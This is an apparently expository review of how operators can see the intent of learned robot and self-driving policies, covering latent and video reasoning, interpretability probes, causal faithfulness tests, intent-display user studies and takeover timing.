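The output an operator can read is often the slowest for a policy to produce. Generating a short reasoning trace takes up most of Alpamayo-R1's computing time, and generating video usually takes longer than generating a trace. Developers who want a fast robot therefore have a reason to remove these outputs, unless the robot performs worse without them, which several teams have tested.

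### Video in training only

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a WAM that learns to predict video but generates none on the robot. During training, one part of the network turns noise into future frames, while another part, the action expert, turns noise into commands. The action expert can read features of the current camera image but not of the future frames, so the robot can run without them. When the robot runs, the video part processes the current image once, and the action expert computes a chunk of commands from the result.

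To find out what the missing video costs, they trained three more versions of the same policy.

| Version | Success on RoboTwin | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Video in training only (Fast-WAM) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and commands generated together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video generated first, then commands | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video in training or on the robot | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training Fast-WAM to predict video raised its RoboTwin score by 8 points, but generating video at run time did not raise it further. Fast-WAM, which skips that step, took 190 milliseconds per call, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first. In towel folding on a physical robot, the version never trained to predict video succeeded only 10% of the time.

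The averages hide large differences between tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in more than 90% of trials, while both versions that generated video succeeded in only about half. Some of this gap may be luck in training, but it means a developer could not fix the missing display simply by running a video-generating version alongside Fast-WAM, because the operator would be watching the predictions of a policy that fails at different tasks.

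### Unfamiliar scenes

Yuan and colleagues tested mostly in conditions that resembled the training data. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes were familiar, because the policies had trained on 25,000 demonstrations with the same kind of randomisation. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, used the same architecture and training settings but also tested the policies in less familiar conditions. On ordinary LIBERO tasks they found the same near-tie, with 97.8% for a policy that generated video with its commands and 96.9% for one that did not predict the future when running on the robot. The gap was large in the less familiar conditions.

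| Test (LIBERO tasks) | Video generated with commands | No future on the robot | One pass over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered camera, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, seen only as video without commands | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The last column is the team's own policy, Simple-WAM, which came out of a further experiment. The team ran the video part of the policy that generated video for only the first of its ten refinement passes, when the future frames are still pure noise. On one set of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the policy with no future by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

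Noise contains no information about the cup, so the benefit must come from what the network does with it. The video part has learned to turn noise in those positions into a predicted future, and its internal features there probably already reflect that prediction. When the team replaced the noise with zeros, success on new tasks seen only as video fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. The team suggests this happened because the video model had never received such inputs in its original training.

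The two studies are compatible. In familiar scenes, a policy can learn all it needs from video during training. In unfamiliar ones, it does better if it also models the future while running on the robot, though it doesn't need to produce a finished picture. Tang and colleagues likewise found that adding noise to the predicted frames barely affected the motion. Zhou and colleagues used a single video model, with 5 billion parameters and no earlier training on robot data, and leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

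Simple-WAM takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the policy that generates video and 62 for the one that doesn't predict the future. Its advantage over the video-generating policy was largest where the camera images had changed. Zhou and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images corrupt the generated future, whereas the pure noise Simple-WAM uses instead contains no prediction to corrupt. The video would therefore be least accurate in the scenes where operators most needed it, and developers now have a faster policy that does better in those scenes without generating any video.

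An engineer could still get a rough picture from the single pass. The network learns to predict the difference between the noise $\epsilon$ and the true future $y$, so subtracting its prediction $\hat{u}$ from the noise gives an estimate of the future:

$$\hat{y} = \epsilon - \hat{u} \approx \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid \text{current image, instruction}\,]$$

Given pure noise, the network predicts an average over every future that could follow, because the noise contains no information about which one to draw. If half the demonstrations go left of the vase and half go right, the picture would probably be a blur with traces of the arm on both sides. The blur might accurately show what the network has computed so far. But the action expert reads the network's internal features and never receives this picture, so someone would have to test whether the arm's motion depends on anything in it.

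### Text in training only

Something similar seems to hold for reasoning traces. In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to work in three modes, selected by a marker in the input. In "act" mode it outputs commands directly. In "think" mode it first writes a short text, such as "carry the red triangle to the mug" with a rough direction of movement. In "follow" mode it follows a text that someone else supplies.

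On nine simulated tasks, with either 300 or 3,000 training demonstrations, the hybrid policy in act mode beat a policy trained without text and generally beat one that always wrote text first. It also ran about three times as fast as the policy that wrote text. Act and think modes succeeded about equally often, so the benefit of the text seems to come from training. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that William Chen and others (2025) also improved policies by training them on reasoning, in some cases dropping the text at random.

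The benefit of adding text to the training depends on the model's earlier training. It raised success on LIBERO from 92.1% to 93.7% when the team started from a model with no robot training, but made no difference when they started from OpenVLA, which had already been trained on a large collection of robot recordings.

Nobody has yet tested text the way Zhou and colleagues tested video. On a physical arm, hybrid training raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 29% to 54%, with few trials per task, but the policy ran only in act mode. The closest evidence comes from Karnik and colleagues, whose arm did no worse in altered scenes without its text, though its instruction always named the right task. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that correct text from the simulator's own planner could improve success, and they expect text on the robot to still help with tasks that need memory or complex reasoning.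 So text probably helps when it contains something the policy would not otherwise work out.

They suggest using think mode to read the policy's intentions. That works if the robot also moves in think mode, because its motion is then computed partly from the text, though at a third of the speed. If the robot moves in act mode while a copy writes text for the screen, the copy is just another narrator, since its text doesn't affect the motion. The team noticed that the robot behaves differently in the two modes, though it succeeds about equally often in both, so watching it in think mode wouldn't tell an operator exactly what it will do in act mode.

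### Reasoning in vectors

Some developers want the policy to reason before it moves but don't think the reasoning needs to be in words. Their policies compute a few vectors, or lists of numbers, and pass them to the action head.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models*, train a separate network on videos to compress the change from each frame to the next into a few vectors chosen from a fixed list called a codebook. Their policy, LAWA, learns to predict the coming series of changes, and its action expert reads that prediction. They call the vectors "future intentions" but define the term narrowly, as the predicted changes that the action expert can read. This is closest to the expected outcome among the senses of intent described earlier.

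On the altered LIBERO scenes, LAWA succeeded 74.4% of the time. The team's own versions of Fast-WAM and of a video-generating policy succeeded 60.0% and 70.4% of the time, which is independent evidence of the gap that Zhou and colleagues found. LAWA also took 42.9% less time per chunk than the video-generating policy.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, use at most two "thought" vectors for each stretch of 16 actions. To make the thoughts useful beyond the network that produced them, they require a second copy of the policy to predict the right actions from the same thoughts, which they describe as making the reasoning verifiable. But the copy's weights are a running average of the original's over roughly the last few hundred training steps, so the check shows only that the thoughts help a nearly identical network to act. It doesn't give a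 person any way to read them.

A person sees the thoughts as a plot, which projects them onto the two directions in which they vary most and shows each run as a moving point. In one run, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when somebody threw them to the right. The point began on the path typical of runs with the socks on the left and ended near the place typical of runs with the socks on the right. In another run, people threw irrelevant objects onto the table, and the point stayed in place until the green socks arrived.

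An operator could learn something from such a plot only by comparing it with earlier runs whose outcomes they know. The point might also move because the camera image has changed, whether or not the arm will respond.

### Turning vectors back into words or pictures

LAWA already has part of what a display would need. To learn the codebook, it trains a compressing network together with a decoder that rebuilds the next frame from the current frame and the vectors for the change. An engineer could run this decoder on the robot, starting from the live camera image and applying one predicted change after another. Errors would build up from frame to frame. Good results on recorded video also wouldn't guarantee good pictures on the robot, because LAWA never rounds the policy's predictions to the nearest codebook entry, so they may not match any entry.

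To get a plan in words, an engineer would train a decoder to turn the policy's latent vectors into sentences. The title of *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), a policy that Wu, Matsushima and Ota cite, describes its method as "verbalizable latent planning", meaning that its vectors can be put into words. Continuous Reasoning has no such decoder.

The decoder is a trained network that learns from example sentences, usually from an observer, so it can go wrong in the same way as the narrated robot's captions. If the thought vector contains some trace of the vase, the decoder may produce "going left around the vase" even though the action head ignores that part of the vector.

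So the decoder needs tests for grounding, consistency and causal faithfulness. Testing causal faithfulness takes a little more work than it does for text, because an engineer has to change the vector, decode it again, and check that the new sentence and the new motion changed in the same way. If the sentence changes but the motion doesn't, the decoder is reading something the arm doesn't use.

*ObjDream* (2026), which includes a decoder that predicts where objects will be, is a good example of such checks. The evaluation compares the decoder's predictions with a forecast in which nothing moves. It also reports separate results for objects that do move, since a decoder could otherwise score well by copying objects' current positions. A further test changes only the actions given to the decoder. The predictions changed in response, but *ObjDream* cautions that this doesn't establish that they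 would be correct for arbitrary actions.

### Reading the activations directly

A policy with no thoughts at all still has activations, and researchers have found ways to extract information from them. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight and adds the results:

$$\phi(h) = w^{\top}h + b$$

Engineers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the total matches a known quantity from recorded runs, such as the gripper's height.

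Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a probe on $\pi_{0.5}$ to estimate how much of a task remains. The label is 1 at the start of a successful run and falls steadily to 0 at the end. On the robot, they compare the probe's estimate $\hat{\zeta}$ with the value expected after time $t$, given that successful runs last $\mu$ on average:

$$s = \hat{\zeta} - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

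If putting a cup on a shelf usually takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe then reads 0.8 instead of 0.5, the score is the difference, 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the monitor separated failures from successes at about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on physical robots. It needs no examples of failure and almost no extra computing.

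This would usefully show an operator that the robot has fallen behind, but not what it is trying to do. A robot that smoothly put the wrong cup on the shelf might well score as on schedule.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can also recover, from some representations, how a physical quantity will change if the robot carries out a given set of actions. In principle, a display could use this to show the expected height of the cup over the next second without generating video.

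A probe finds only what engineers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of features, typically several times as many as there are numbers in the activation. For an activation $h$, it computes a strength $\alpha_i$ for each feature $i$ and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the features' directions $u_i$. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

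The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features at a time, so each feature tends to represent one recurring pattern. Someone then has to work out what that pattern is.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, name a policy's internal features by a fixed rule. They list concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature after a concept if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is strongly active, and keep the name only if this also holds on runs not used to choose it. An earlier study by Aiden Swann and others had found that at most one feature in ten was general, and that most were active only in a narrow set of scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging all the activations from one moment into a single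 vector. When they kept the activations separate, they found names that held on a task the autoencoder had not been trained on.

In simulation, the features worked well as a failure alarm for $\pi_{0.5}$, separating failures from successes with a score of 0.99 and raising false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a physical robot, the same monitor scored only 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task, partly because the operator stopped each failing run within about two seconds.

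They are much worse at explaining what went wrong. A language model turned the record of active features into short notes, which gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. The team attributes this to the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of the tasks.

The notes also describe a concept as something the policy "did not represent" if its feature never activated. This goes too far, since the activations may contain the information without a separate feature for it. On the physical robot, the team's own linear probes found every concept on the list. An operator who reads "vase not represented" on a screen should therefore treat it only as a hint.

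### Finding information and showing that the policy uses it

Finding the vase's position in the activations doesn't show that it affects the arm. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the network.

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked information from passing between specific parts of two policies. When they stopped $\pi_{0.5}$'s action head from reading the image features, its success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 96% to 4%. Stopping the action head from reading the words of the instruction left success at 96.5%. However, blocking the earlier exchange between words and image features cut success to 11.5%, so the instruction seems to reach the arm through the image features. In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the action output from reading the text reduced success to zero on all four sets of LIBERO tasks.

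These results show which routes the policies need, at least when a researcher cuts them abruptly, but not what information travels along each route. Shi and colleagues also edited the instructions to name a different object. Changing a moka pot to a frying pan lowered success from 75% to 30%, but other edits had little effect, and the robot often stayed biased towards the original task.

A heat map of a policy's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes, could mislead operators. In measurements of $\pi_{0.5}$, attention shifted as a task moved from the stove to the moka pot, but the single brightest spot fell on the robot or a relevant object only 63% of the time.

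A more precise test is to hold one feature at a high value while the robot runs. Ahmed and colleagues did this with features named for directions of movement. On OpenVLA, the features had the expected effect for 12 of 14 concepts, and the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. On $\pi_{0.5}$, turning up a feature named for movement along one axis made the arm go the other way. The share of steps in the named direction fell from 36% to 6%, while turning up random features gave 48%.

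The feature's name still predicted the arm's movement on ordinary runs, because the feature was active just before the arm moved in the named direction. Ahmed and colleagues also found that every other direction in the activations that predicted the same movement, including those from ordinary probes, had the same reversed effect. They conclude that the feature identifies a quantity through which the policy acts. That seems right, but it falls short of causal faithfulness, because an operator who tried to correct the arm by turning up "move right" would send it left.

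### Can anyone verify that a VLA reasons about physics?

Chen, Manchester and Chen take a more pessimistic view in a 2026 paper whose full title says that VLAs "Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning". Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, divide what a policy needs into two parts. The semantic part $z^{\text{sem}}$ covers what the objects are and what the instruction means. The physical part $z^{\text{phys}}$ covers things like weight and friction. They say that the field quietly assumes

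$$\pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}}, z^{\text{phys}}) \approx \pi(a \mid z^{\text{sem}})$$

so that a policy which understands the scene will also handle it well. Their argument against relying on this has roughly three steps:

1. Vision-language models learn from still images and text, which don't show what happens when somebody pushes or lifts an object.
2. Researchers judge VLAs mainly by how often they complete tasks, and a high success rate could come from physical skill, from recognising the scene, or from test tasks that resemble the training data.
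3. Rising success rates are therefore no evidence that VLAs have learned physics.

The first step applies to the original vision-language model but less to the finished robot policy, because engineers further train the original model on recordings of robots lifting and pushing things, often with the arm's joint readings. WAMs start from video, which shows objects falling and sliding. Text also contains a fair amount of physics, such as the fact that cast-iron pans are heavy. A photograph can't show which of two identical opaque cups is full and which is empty, but a person couldn't tell by looking either.

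The second step is much stronger. Even the demanding tests described above mostly change how a scene looks. None of the seven kinds of change in the altered LIBERO scenes affects the weight of a cup, so a policy could do well on all of them and still spill a full cup.

Individual runs can also provide evidence that success rates don't. Chen, Manchester and Chen describe cases in which an older policy, RT-2, found and approached the right object but then couldn't control a rolling pen. Someone watching such a run can tell that the robot interpreted the request correctly but failed at physical control, though not whether more robot data would have fixed the problem.

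The paper's conclusion is also weaker than its title. The paper accepts that the assumption can be tested in principle, and proposes keeping the instruction and the type of object the same while varying the weight or friction, so that the robot needs a different motion to succeed. A related test would ask the robot for "the heavier cup". Neither test requires access to the network's activations. If a robot adjusted its grip correctly across many weights, including ones outside its training data, that would be good evidence of physical skill as the paper defines it. It wouldn't establish that the network reasons in any stronger sense, but an operator doesn't need that.

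Another of their complaints is that benchmarks contain only tasks the robot can do, so they don't show whether a policy would recognise an impossible one. This matters more for a robot with no readable plan. A vision-language model can often point out that a request makes no sense, but it may lose that ability when trained on robot commands. If somebody asks for a cup to be put on a full shelf, a policy that writes text might at least write that the shelf is full. Fast-WAM can only output motion, so the operator would first see the problem when the cup pushed something off the shelf.

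## What operators gain from seeing a learned policy's intent

A display of a robot's intent is useful only if it helps operators act better, such as by stopping a bad motion sooner or leaving a good one alone. The clearest experiments on this used robots that store a goal or route as explicit data, so researchers could display the robot's actual goal or route. An end-to-end policy may have no such data, so its operators may benefit less.

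### Showing people the robot's goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses which object the person wants and helps the arm towards it. The arm's command $u$ is a mixture:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the software's command towards the object it has guessed, and $\alpha$ grows with the software's confidence. If the guess is wrong, the person has to fight the arm's pull, perhaps without knowing why it pulls.

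Twenty-five people used the arm to stock a two-level shelf and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. Each tried plain joystick control, shared autonomy with no feedback, and shared autonomy with each of four kinds of feedback about the software's guess at the target object. A tablet showed either a box around the guessed object or boxes around every candidate with confidence scores. Headphones played either the name of the guessed object or a list of candidates with percentages. The guessing software stayed the same throughout.

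With any of the four kinds of feedback, the software's guess matched the person's real goal more of the time and changed less often during a trial. The four kinds did not differ significantly on either measure. Belsare and colleagues treat changes in the guess as corrections because the guess follows the joystick, so the number of changes is an indirect measure of how often people had to intervene.

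Trust improved less consistently. Only the single box raised it significantly, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The preferred amount of detail also depended on the task. For the shelf, 52% of people liked the boxes with scores best and 24% liked the single box best. For the cluttered sorting table, 48% preferred the single box and 16% the boxes with scores, and one participant said they ignored the labels and numbers.

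The box on the tablet came from an object detector and a separate program that infers intent, not from an end-to-end policy. The same program supplies the goal for $u_r$, so the display is causally faithful by design. When the box surrounds the wrong object, the software is pulling the arm towards that object. A VLA has no such goal variable to display. A screen could draw a box around the cup because the instruction contains the word "cup", but the box would stay on the cup even if the arm reached for the vase.

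### Showing the goal through the motion

Some robots can do without a screen. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the arm moves in a way that reveals its guess. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the shortest path to one looks like the shortest path to the other. The software therefore gives each possible move $a$ a legibility score:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \log \pi_H(a \mid \theta^{*}) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^{*}} \pi_H(a \mid \theta)$$

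$\pi_H(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a person heading for object $\theta$ would make move $a$, and $\theta^{*}$ is the guessed object. Suppose the guessed object is the cup, and a move has a probability of 0.4 for a person heading for the cup and 0.1 for a person heading for the vase. Its legibility score is $\log(0.4/0.1)$, or about 1.4. A move that is equally likely for both objects scores zero. The software picks the move with the best combination of legibility and closeness to the goal.

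In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. When the simulation paused halfway, they had to say which target the program had predicted. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary assistance, close to the 50% expected by chance, and in 96% or 99% with legible assistance, depending on how much weight the software gave to legibility. In a second study, 15 people used a physical arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion cut their joystick effort by 27%, but each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

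Here the robot shows its intent through its motion, so the display can't differ from what the arm does. But the score needs a list of candidate objects and one current guess, both of which came from a separate program. A VLA has neither, although its developers could perhaps use demonstrations to teach it to move legibly. Liu and colleagues did not test a confident wrong guess, but they warn that legible motion could make one harder for the user to ignore.

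### Turning a planned path into speech

Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), in *CoRI*, translated a robot's planned trajectory into spoken sentences. Their software splits the trajectory wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each piece on the camera image, using colour to show speed and force. One AI model describes the drawings and another writes a sentence for each piece. The robot starts speaking before it moves, so the listener gets some warning.

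Sixteen people sat through mock bathing, mock shaving and feeding, and compared the robot's generated speech with silence and with a scripted line that named only the body part the arm was heading for. They rated the generated speech significantly higher on all six questions, including how well they understood what the robot was going to do. However, the question about prediction asked how confident they felt, and nobody checked whether their predictions were right.

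Wang and colleagues used a language model to check the sentences against written descriptions of the real plan. It estimated an average probability of 0.95 that a sentence followed from the description, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for the scripted line, so the speech was mostly accurate as well as popular.

The sentences came from a separate narrator that receives the robot's actual trajectory. It can therefore describe the motion accurately, unlike a narrator that has only the camera feed, even if its account of the purpose is a guess.

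The difficulty with a VLA is that its plans are short. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method supports preplanned trajectories but not learned policies that output short-horizon actions, partly because the language models are too slow. A one-second action chunk lasts only long enough to say about three words at an ordinary pace.

### Displays that are wrong on purpose

No published experiment seems to have put people in charge of a robot run by a VLA or a WAM, shown them the policy's own path, video or reasoning trace, and falsified some of what they saw. That experiment would be the most direct test of whether these displays help people catch failures.

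Related studies measured preference instead, so a convincing display would do well in them even if it were false. For *UniDrive* (2026), 25 licensed drivers chose which of several models' explanations of risky road scenes they preferred. For *MIND-V* (2025), 30 volunteers with technical backgrounds judged whether generated videos of robots followed the instruction and looked physically plausible.

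Most of the methods needed for a better test already exist. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people watch a robot signal its intent and then choose its next move from a list, so their answers can be scored as right or wrong. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) used recorded robot runs with planned failures, so that every remote supervisor saw the same mistake at the same moment, and logged when each one stepped in. A team could do this with recorded VLA runs, attach the real trace to some and a plausible false one to others, and compare when people pressed the stop button.

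The closest existing experiment is *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), which showed 232 people videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw the same drive three times, with different explanations that the researchers had written. In one example, the car brakes for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation gives that reason, a partly wrong one gives a cyclist as the reason, and a wholly wrong one describes the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

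| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would rely on the car instead of taking control | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, right reason | 4.59 | 37% | 5.16 |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.48 | 24% | 3.68 |
| Wrong action, wrong reason | 2.71 | 16% | 2.84 |

The car drove identically and correctly every time, but people rated its driving as worse when the explanation was wrong. Their confidence dropped about half a point more when the wrongly described manoeuvre would have caused an accident.

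Whether those people were mistaken depends on where the text comes from. If the same network writes the explanation and steers the car, a false reason is some evidence that it has misperceived the road, and a careful passenger should become warier. If a separate system writes the explanation, the error is evidence only about that system, and people would be taking control from a car that was driving well. Alpamayo 1.5's traces were unreliable in a third of Yu and colleagues' deliberately varied scenes, so a dashboard that displayed all of them could make passengers lose much of their confidence in a good driving model.

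The experiment did not test the case that matters most for safety, in which a car drives badly while its caption is reassuring. The errors it did include were also easy to notice, because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist and each participant could compare three versions of the same clip.

### Errors that people miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that subtler errors are harder to catch. In the study, 800 online workers each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story. The researchers started with sound explanations and introduced known errors into some of them.

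| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 15.5% |
| Missing a key step or fact | 39.4% |
| Contradicting itself | 69.0% |
| Containing an invented detail | 66.3% |

About one reader in six reported an error where there was none, and omissions raised the rate of reported errors only 24 percentage points above that. Omissions also barely lowered agreement with the verdict. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 39% compared with neutral wording, while agreement and stated trust stayed about the same. People tended to trust the system when they agreed with its verdict, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

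The workers were judging moral questions rather than supervising a robot arm, and they had no stop button and no property at risk. But the result is discouraging for the most dangerous caption in the cup example, "Moving straight to the shelf", when a glass vase stands in the way. The caption describes the planned motion accurately but omits the vase. Driving traces also tend to be short, unhedged statements, a tone that made Park and colleagues' readers less critical. A policy could learn to hedge, but the hedges would help only if they appeared more often when the policy was wrong.

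### Can anyone foresee a mistake in an imagined video?

*Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tries to answer this for three WAMs that moved objects around a simulated table. The researchers took one predicted video from each of 864 runs, usually the first that the policy made with its gripper within 10 centimetres of an object. They had planned to ask people what each video showed, but instead they had two vision-language models label which object would move, in which direction, and where it would end up.

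The researchers then trained a classifier to forecast two kinds of mistake, handling the wrong object and releasing the right one in the wrong place. Its inputs were the object positions from the simulator and the planned actions, and adding the video labels did not improve its forecasts. The Brier error (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened) rose from 0.0401 to 0.0409, a difference that could be due to chance.

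This result doesn't show that the videos are useless. The two labelling models agreed on where the object would end up in only 20% of videos, and on every question in only 6%. The classifier also had exact positions, which a human operator would have to judge by eye. The researchers treat the result as inconclusive.

The videos' short length may explain part of the failure. Each covered at most 32 actions at 15 per second, or 2.1 seconds, and when the gripper reaches an object, the next two seconds are mostly grasping and lifting. According to the labels, 78% of the videos showed only upward movement. If the labels are right, those videos ended before showing the wrong shelf.

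### Does the warning arrive in time?

An operator needs a signal and enough time to react to it. Researchers measure drivers' reaction time as takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines this as the interval between an alert and the driver's first deliberate use of the wheel or brake. The review cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records from four makers of self-driving cars give a lower average of 1.14 seconds on real roads.

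The time left for the takeover to have an effect is

$$\text{spare time} = L - c - r - T$$

where $L$ is how far ahead the display reaches, $c$ is the time to compute it, $r$ is the time to read any text and $T$ is the takeover time. The table assumes that people read about four words a second. It also assumes that the mistake lies at the very end of what the display covers, which is the most favourable case.

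| What the screen shows | Look-ahead | Computing and reading | Spare time if $T$ = 2.72 s | Spare time if $T$ = 1.14 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreenWAM's chunk or imagined video | 1.0 s | 0.1 s | −1.9 s | −0.3 s |
| DreamZero's chunk or imagined video | 1.6 s | 0.4 s | −1.5 s | +0.1 s |
| Subgoal text for a five-second reach, "Now I need to pick up the soup" | 5 s | 2 s | +0.3 s | +1.9 s |
| Alpamayo 1.5's path | 6.4 s | 0.1 s | +3.6 s | +5.2 s |
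| Alpamayo 1.5's trace, 12 words long | 6.4 s | 3.1 s | +0.6 s | +2.2 s |
| MolmoAct's path, 20 seconds before the end of a task | 20 s | not included | +17.3 s | +18.9 s |

By this estimate, an arm's action chunk comes too late for an average takeover, and so does an imagined video that covers only the chunk, as in the work of Sidorov and colleagues. A path to the end of the task comes early enough, as does a car's path. Text can come early enough, but reading it takes up most of the time gained. Alpamayo's path leaves enough spare time to brake hard from 50 kilometres per hour to a stop, which takes about 2.3 seconds at 6 metres per second squared, but its trace does not.

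The takeover figures are only a rough guide to supervising a robot. Many come from drivers who were reading or on the phone when an alarm sounded. An operator who is already watching, with a finger on the button, should react faster. But a drawn path doesn't trigger an alarm, so the operator also has to notice that the path is wrong.

Stopping an arm is also simpler than taking over a car. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator took 3 to 10 seconds to assume manual control across 20 trials, but this was measured from when the robot stopped, so the delay slowed the work without endangering anyone. A one-second chunk might be just long enough for an alert person to press a stop button. Engineers could also slow the arm to a third of its normal speed so that a one-second chunk lasts three seconds, although a policy that learned at full speed may not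 work well at that pace.

Some drivers also respond much more slowly than average. In one study in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver one standard deviation slower than that needs 6.2 seconds, nearly all of Alpamayo's look-ahead. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. They caution against very early warnings, which drivers may take for false alarms. That caution probably also applies to very long forecasts from a policy, which are more likely to change before they come true.

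A takeover doesn't end the danger at once. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers from ordinary driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of the events analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the margin became tighter in the next five seconds than it had been in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, so a useful warning has to come early enough to allow for that time too.

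Many such takeovers happen without a request from the car. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. These drivers were responding to something they had noticed themselves, most likely on the road.

### What people see today

In November 2026 Tesla changed what drivers see while its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) runs, and it calls the new display Reality View. Anderson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game*, compares version 15's renderings of vehicles to a modern game. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'*, objects that the display competes with the road for the driver's attention. The blogger smoothY蓝波 (2026), in *特斯拉车机演示街景画得唬人 路面文字会变形*, noticed that the lettering painted on the road changes shape in a demonstration clip, and advised drivers to check their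 surroundings through the window. This is one person's reading of one clip, but warped lettering is a common fault in AI-generated images.

It isn't clear whether the network that steers the car also produces this picture or whether a separate perception system does. As with written explanations, an error such as a missing cyclist is evidence about the steering only if the same network produces both. The picture also mainly shows the car's current surroundings, and if it looks realistic, a driver could easily take it as a sign that the car will respond properly.

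Drivers have complained about errors on Tesla's screen before. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, listed 18 complaints and one media report about cars running FSD at traffic lights. The cars allegedly failed to stop fully, to stay stopped for the whole red light, or to detect and display the right colour. Some drivers also complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do as it approached a red light. Separately, the regulator identified six crashes in which a car running FSD drove into a junction against a red light.

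These are allegations, and the total mixes wrong displays with wrong driving, so it doesn't show how often screen and car disagreed. The two faults would call for different responses. A driver who sees a green light on the screen but a red one through the windscreen has an early, clear reason to brake, because the car probably has the colour wrong. A driver who sees a red light on the screen would reasonably expect the car to stop, and would be slower to react if it didn't.

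Reports of bad driving rarely establish whether the car's display could have helped the driver. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, relays a driver's account of a car on version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. To judge whether the display could have helped in that case, an investigator would need a screen recording and the car's logs. If the screen showed the train, the display was accurate but still falsely reassured the driver.

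Operators of robot arms may have less information about what a robot intends to do. *HELP* (2026) describes a console for supervising several robots that run VLAs. A remote operator watches live video from each robot and can steer any of them with virtual-reality equipment. A second person on the factory floor carries a Bluetooth keyboard and can press a key to force a robot into takeover. Both rely on what the robots are doing at the moment. When a takeover begins, the software deletes the robot's remaining queued actions. A console could draw those actions over the live video while they are queued.
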